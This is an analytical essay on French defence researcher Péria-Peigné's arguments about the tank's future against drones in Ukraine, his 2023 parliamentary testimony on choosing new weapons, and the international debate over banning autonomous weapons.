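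His reasoning also has a gap. If a mine stops a tank and a drone then burns it, the mine may have made the tank easier to hit, but the drone may have kept the crew from recovering it. If up to half of damaged tanks are reused, finishing them off matters a great deal. He has a good answer to the claim that a single cheap drone normally destroys a working tank, but he has not shown that drones are a minor cause of losses.

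He also overstates how many drones it takes to destroy a tank. He writes in his introduction that it almost always takes dozens, even in 2025, but the documented cases of more than 50 mainly involve "turtle tanks", which Russian crews had covered in improvised metal shells.

### Whether anything can replace the tank

Péria-Peigné is more persuasive on the tank's usefulness than on its vulnerability. He defines a tank as obsolete when something simpler, cheaper or easier to obtain does its job better. Tanks clear mines, attack strongpoints and push through gaps in the enemy line, as Ukrainian tanks did in Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. Drones can help with all these tasks, but they do not combine a tank's mobility, protection and firepower. Lighter armoured vehicles suffer even heavier losses than tanks. One Ukrainian soldier told him that if drones make tanks obsolete, infantry are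 at least as vulnerable.

Both armies have changed how they use tanks. They attack in cloudy weather, when drone operators see less, and fit cages and nets over the armour. Russian crews coat the hottest parts of the vehicle to confuse heat-seeking missiles. Jammers helped for a time, but they do not work against drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which made up 15% to 20% of drones at the front by 2025.

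Crews also use tanks as artillery, firing at unseen targets up to 12 km away. Péria-Peigné argues that moving back even a few kilometres reduces the danger, because most common drones have a range of less than 5 km. In a study a year earlier, he and Fayet put the range of most of Ukraine's small attack drones at 2 to 15 km. If the earlier figure is right, a tank would have to fire from near its maximum range to be much safer.

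All this has narrowed the tank's role. Russian assaults with more than a few tanks were common in 2022 and 2023 but later became unusual, and many attackers now ride motorcycles. Tanks mostly support infantry, much as they did in 1917. The "renaissance" in the study's title describes European tank orders better than the fighting in Ukraine.

Ukrainian crews like the protection of Western tanks but find them hard to repair and too specialised in fighting other tanks. The United States reportedly sent about thirty Abrams with only anti-tank ammunition, which is useless against infantry. Péria-Peigné would like France to build a simpler tank of 45 to 55 tonnes, with thicker roof armour and a gun that can also serve as artillery. He suggests a fleet of 300 tanks, with 150 escort vehicles to shoot down drones.

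The cost of escorts is a problem for his argument under Augustine's law, which describes the rising unit cost of weapons. Germany was expected to spend €6 billion to €8 billion on 500 anti-drone turrets, or €12 million to €16 million each. He calls the purchase necessary, and it may be, but a tank that always needs such an escort is much more expensive. His own test of obsolescence includes price, yet he never compares the cost of a protected tank with that of the alternatives.

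He names ground robots as a possible future replacement. In 2025 he considered them too immature for the front line, and noted that Russia's small robotic tanks had disappointed in Syria and had not gone to Ukraine. His proposed French tank would start with modest automation, such as a drone on a cable that gives the crew a view from above, and would have spare space and electrical power for adding more.

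### Tourret's military revolution

In June 2025, Péria-Peigné's Ifri colleague Vincent Tourret went further, arguing in *Design, Destroy, Dominate* that the mass use of drones may amount to a military revolution, a change deep enough to alter how armies fight and organise themselves.

Much of the apparent conflict between Tourret and Péria-Peigné comes from their asking different questions. Tourret asks how drones change war as a whole, while Péria-Peigné asks whether the tank is still useful. Both can be right, just as machine guns and modern artillery transformed infantry fighting in the First World War but armies kept their infantry. Péria-Peigné himself describes a shift "from a war of tankers to a war of drone operators", and he cites Tourret's paper when explaining that armies can no longer mass their tanks without drones seeing them.

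Péria-Peigné and Tourret differ more on how lasting the change will be. Péria-Peigné warns against building a theory of tank warfare on Ukraine's static front, because a war of movement could return, as it briefly did at Kursk. A true revolution would have to last beyond the static front. Tourret allows for this doubt by calling the change only a "potential" revolution.

Péria-Peigné's own work contains good evidence for Tourret's view. Fayet and Péria-Peigné report that Ukraine's use of small drones with a range of about 10 km rose from 10,000 a month in 2023 to 100,000 a month in 2024. Drones used on that scale have changed more than tank tactics, since they play a part in half of tank losses and keep armies from massing their armour. But this does not mean that a government should scrap its tanks. Péria-Peigné has the better case on that narrower question, because an army that gave up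 its tanks in 2025 would have had nothing else to do the same work.

He still held this view on 20 March 2026, when defencenews.sk's *Tanky budúcnosti*, a Slovak article on the future of the tank, described him as far from writing tanks off. The evidence in his study ends in autumn 2025 and is mixed. Fibre-optic drones were spreading and Ukraine was running short of armoured vehicles, yet in October Russia resumed assaults with up to 20 vehicles. His case would weaken if drones regularly stopped tanks on the move without help from mines or artillery. By his own definition, it would fail if ground robots could clear the mines and take the strongpoints more cheaply than tanks.

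## New weapons and a ban on autonomous ones: the 2023 parliamentary hearing

On 13 April 2023, the foreign affairs committee heard Péria-Peigné and Philippe Gros as it prepared its opinion on the military programming law. Péria-Peigné told the members of parliament how he thought France should choose among weapons still in development. The session lasted less than an hour and a half and was mostly about money. Near the end, a deputy asked about banning "killer robots", and Péria-Peigné's short answer remains his clearest public statement on autonomous weapons.

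Gros spoke first. According to the Assemblée nationale transcript, he thought it made little sense to judge artificial intelligence or quantum physics as a whole, because each has so many uses. He said AI was already helping armed forces sort growing masses of data, but was harder to use for supporting decisions or steering autonomous systems, because missions are complex and there is often too little data to train the software. He still expected autonomous machines to take over tedious, dangerous and costly work. He also described lasers that could destroy small drones cheaply, and manoeuvring missiles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound.

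Gros thought French companies were well placed to develop such weapons, but the forces that would use them were already very thin. The army had only one regiment for tactical air defence, and he asked what use excellent lasers would be if that regiment was not ready when France needed it.

### Three tests for a new weapon

Péria-Peigné was more severe. He cited Augustine's law and described France as a medium power whose forces were pulled between too many priorities. He argued that a new weapon that takes money from other units must add at least as much as they lose. As evidence that the forces were already overstretched, he pointed to Warfighter, an exercise with the United States in which the Americans had to provide a third more troops to make the French formation viable.

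Péria-Peigné proposed asking how many units of a new weapon France would buy, what skilled people the weapon would require, and against whom France would use it.

His example on numbers was France's attempt in the 1990s to build the best tank in the world. If a country buys 200 and exports none, he said, the production line closes and it cannot buy more. The tank, the Leclerc, did find an export customer, but even that order did not keep the line open, which supports his argument. Cheap drones do not have this problem, because an army can buy them by the thousand. Gros saw low-cost autonomous systems as one of the main ways to add numbers.

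Péria-Peigné said that the forces already struggled to recruit, train and keep specialists, since civilian companies pay far more. They also needed manufacturers' help to keep equipment working in peacetime, and he thought this dependence would be much more dangerous in a war. Recruitment is particularly difficult for AI, because the forces would be competing with technology companies for engineers. He did not discuss whether autonomy might ease the shortage by letting one operator control several drones.

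### Whether France would fight without the United States

The two witnesses disagreed about what kind of enemy France should prepare for. Gros had already told the committee that France should plan above all for an intense war against an opponent of equal strength, fought alongside a few allies and without American leadership or even participation. He wanted a few very advanced weapons to break into defended territory, then many cheaper ones to win the fight.

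Péria-Peigné doubted that France would ever fight such a war. France had not intervened against Bashar al-Assad's Syria once the United States decided to stay out. He expected France to face an enemy with the most advanced equipment only in a coalition with the Americans, who would bring their own advanced weapons. He therefore thought French versions were worth developing only if they added more than a marginal benefit.

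Syria is weak evidence for this, because France could choose whether to intervene there but might have much less choice if someone attacked an ally. His argument also relies on American help, and in 2025 he and Élie Tenenbaum wrote that Europe should depend less on the United States. If the Americans did not come, a French weapon that seems minor compared with theirs could be the only one available. Gros had the better argument here, though his scenario would also be more expensive to prepare for, and he admitted that France could not afford everything.

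The committee's chairman, Jean-Louis Bourlanges, asked Péria-Peigné which weapons he had in mind. He named none, to avoid falling out with people, but gave quantum technology as an example of a field that requires enormous sums. He preferred to build on French strengths, such as space and hypersonic missiles, and later added naval drones. Hypersonic missiles are an odd choice by his own criteria, because they are so expensive that France would probably buy few, and they are most useful against the kind of well-defended enemy he did not expect France to fight alone.

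### "Calais lace"

Laetitia Saint-Paul, the rapporteur drafting the committee's opinion, wanted France to keep working across the whole range of weapons. She mainly feared that it would miss a key technology, and quoted a saying among scientists that nobody invented the laser by improving the candle. She said France had completely missed drones and was now missing artificial intelligence.

Péria-Peigné replied that the range of possible weapons had been widening for thirty years while French defence resources had not grown. When another deputy, Éric Woerth, asked whether an army did not need the whole range to fight, he answered that France might have the best anti-tank missile and the best frigates in the world, but only in tiny quantities. He said a country that tries to cover everything this way ends up with "dentelle de Calais" (Calais lace), a delicate fabric full of holes that an enemy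 with much cruder weapons can tear at any one point.

The image describes the French forces well, but it does not show that France must give up whole fields. Gros distinguished having some capability in every field from seeking the most advanced equipment in each. France could stay broad and accept simpler weapons. He added that early research costs little compared with the big programmes, and that the hard choices begin with expensive demonstrators. A country can therefore research widely and still buy selectively, which answers much of Saint-Paul's worry.

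Her example of drones only partly supports her argument. Gros said the failure happened because military staffs hesitated over what they needed and politicians hesitated over industry. Spreading money across more technologies would not have fixed that. Even so, the case is a warning for anyone who wants to concentrate on a few priorities, because France's planners also had priorities in the years when it neglected armed drones. Péria-Peigné himself said later in the session that going from high sophistication to low is much easier than the reverse, which is a good reason to keep up with new technology.

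He also argued that cuts to conventional equipment can hurt new weapons, because companies with too few orders have less to spend on research. The bill stretched out deliveries, and the 2035 target for a new light helicopter had fallen from 180 aircraft to 70. He expected Arquus, an armoured-vehicle maker and later an Ifri donor, to close about half its sites.

### Lecoq's call for a ban

Jean-Paul Lecoq, a Communist deputy, thought international treaties should ban many of the new weapons, such as killer robots. He wanted disarmament conferences to discuss limits on hypersonic and anti-satellite missiles, weapons in space, lethal autonomous weapons and cyber weapons, and cited the ban on anti-personnel mines as a precedent.

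Péria-Peigné said he understood the anxiety, but did not think that banning lasers, which can shoot down drones, was the first priority. Lecoq had not mentioned lasers. They were an easy example because aiming a laser at a drone raises few of the concerns raised by a machine that chooses human targets. A ban can also be narrow. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons, has had a protocol since 1995 that bans lasers designed to blind people but does not cover anti-drone lasers.

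He then said that France was struggling to equip itself even with remotely piloted drones whose automation was limited to taking off, landing and flying to an area. French forces were indeed far from having the machines Lecoq feared, but this is a weak argument against a treaty. A country without autonomous weapons gives up little by renouncing them, and it has as much reason as any other to want limits on its enemies' autonomous weapons.

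He also noted that many people object to the term "killer robots" because of the emotions it arouses. The objection has some merit. In November 2020, media around the world reported that an Israeli "killer robot" had assassinated the Iranian physicist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, but a human operator had fired the gun remotely, with help from AI.

His main objection was that a ban on the whole range of new weapons would deprive France of great potential. This is convincing against a blanket ban but does not cover a treaty limited to weapons that choose and attack people without human approval. France already had a position between the two. According to a report from EGE, a Paris school that teaches competitive intelligence, France rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons but allows partly autonomous ones under strict conditions, provided that humans keep effective control. Péria-Peigné did not mention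 this distinction, which the defence ministry's ethics committee had supported in 2021. Gros said he entirely agreed with Péria-Peigné, and neither witness discussed a narrower treaty.

Finally, Péria-Peigné argued that if France abstained from autonomous weapons, states with different values would not. The mine treaty lends this some support, since Russia, China and the United States never joined it, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave after Russia invaded Ukraine. Autonomous weapons would be even harder to police than mines, because a software update could turn a remotely piloted drone into one that picks its own targets. But the same objection applies to almost any arms treaty, and states have sometimes accepted limits that their rivals refused. A treaty can also make a weapon harder to sell or to use openly.

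He rejected a ban on all new weapons, but did not say whether a person should approve each attack, supervise the weapon and be able to stop it, or only decide where and when to release it. His answer does not show that he supports weapons without human control. He was answering a long question in a few sentences, and nobody asked a follow-up question.

Searches under his name found no later statement on AI in weapons or on the control of autonomous ones. None of the studies on his Ifri page up to February 2026 is devoted to either subject. His 2025 tank study comes closest, but its passages on ground robots do not cover who should decide when they fire.

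### Ifri's specialist on autonomous weapons

In his answer to Lecoq, Péria-Peigné said that Ifri had worked a great deal on autonomous weapons the year before. He was probably referring to *Deus ex machina* (2022), a study by Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, who signed it as Laure de Rochegonde and now directs the institute's center for the geopolitics of technology. She wrote it in partnership with the Observatory on Future Conflicts, where Péria-Peigné worked.

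She classified weapons by the human's role in the decision to attack. A person "in the loop" must approve an attack, while a person "on the loop" watches and can step in. She reserved the word "autonomous" for weapons that leave people out of the loop, and wrote that developing these was neither desirable nor yet possible. She still wanted France to adopt more limited autonomous functions quickly and become the best "fast follower" behind the United States, China and Russia. Péria-Peigné held a similar view, but she also examined the dangers, including hacking, misplaced trust in the machine and the spread of weapons to armed groups, as well as doubts that software could respect the laws of war.

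De Roucy-Rochegonde is more pessimistic in her more recent *L’Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?* (2026), where she argues that AI is changing the nature of war because it changes the people who wage it. She argues that human approval can become a formality. Israeli operators using Lavender, a program that proposed targets in Gaza, had only a few tens of seconds to validate each one. They knew what kinds of intelligence the software used, but not why it had selected a particular person. The human "in the loop" may then have little more than a veto, and it is hard to say who is responsible for a wrongful death.

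She also cites the bombing of a school in Minab, which killed 168 people in early 2026 during the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. That case is less clear, because Amnesty International blamed outdated intelligence, which caused wrongful strikes long before AI. Lavender is better evidence for her argument. It is also a problem for both the French position and Péria-Peigné's silence, because requiring a human to approve every strike achieves little if that person has no time to think.

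### The weapons arrive before the rules

On 10 June 2026 the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that fully autonomous systems had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier, during a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. Lausson (2026) reported the news in France in *« Tout ce qu'il voit sera détruit »*, drawing on a New Scientist investigation, and described it as the first time AI-equipped drones had killed soldiers without human validation. By this account, the weapon that de Roucy-Rochegonde had considered impossible in May 2022 killed soldiers about two years later, roughly a year after Péria-Peigné spoke to the committee.

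The account comes from a manufacturer, and de Roucy-Rochegonde notes that "combat proven" is a valuable label in the arms trade. There are similar accounts of other weapons, some clearer than others. In Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, an analyst at the Institute for the Study of War said that Ukraine's Hornet, a $6,000 attack drone with a range of more than 100 km, can recognise a Russian truck and select it as a target without a link to its pilot. But he added that AI's precise role in the drone was unclear, and neither the maker nor the Ukrainian army would explain it. Ukraine has also accused Russia of killing three Ukrainians with a drone piloted entirely by AI, according to *Un drone entièrement piloté par l'IA tue 3 Ukrainiens* (2026), an article on the French site Developpez.

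Armies want such weapons partly because jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that can finish the attack alone, such as the Hornet, is much harder to stop. Péria-Peigné was right that a ban would mean giving up something useful. His remark about French backwardness is less accurate now. The French army plans to have its first robotic combat unit, under a project called Pendragon, from the summer of 2027. It would have about fifteen ground robots and sixty aerial drones able to carry out missions fully autonomously, though this does not necessarily mean that they would choose human targets.

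The 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 for a review conference. Ifri's *« Robots tueurs »* (2026), published beforehand, explained that they would have to decide whether to open negotiations on autonomous weapons. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had asked for negotiations to begin by the end of the year. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Belgium, proposed starting them.

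According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to continue talks for two more years and "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but without any commitment to binding rules. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Russia blocked formal negotiations, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), and campaigners accused the United States of also resisting stronger language.

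This outcome supports Péria-Peigné's prediction that some states would not abstain, but not his explanation of it. He had expected refusals from states that do not share French values, yet campaigners also blamed the United States, France's most powerful ally. Russia and the United States are both developing these weapons and want fewer limits on doing so. Most countries at the conference supported work towards a treaty, and they could negotiate one among themselves, as other states did on landmines in 1997. Such a treaty would not bind the armies most likely to use autonomous weapons against France, and neither Lecoq nor the campaigners in Geneva have a good answer to that problem.
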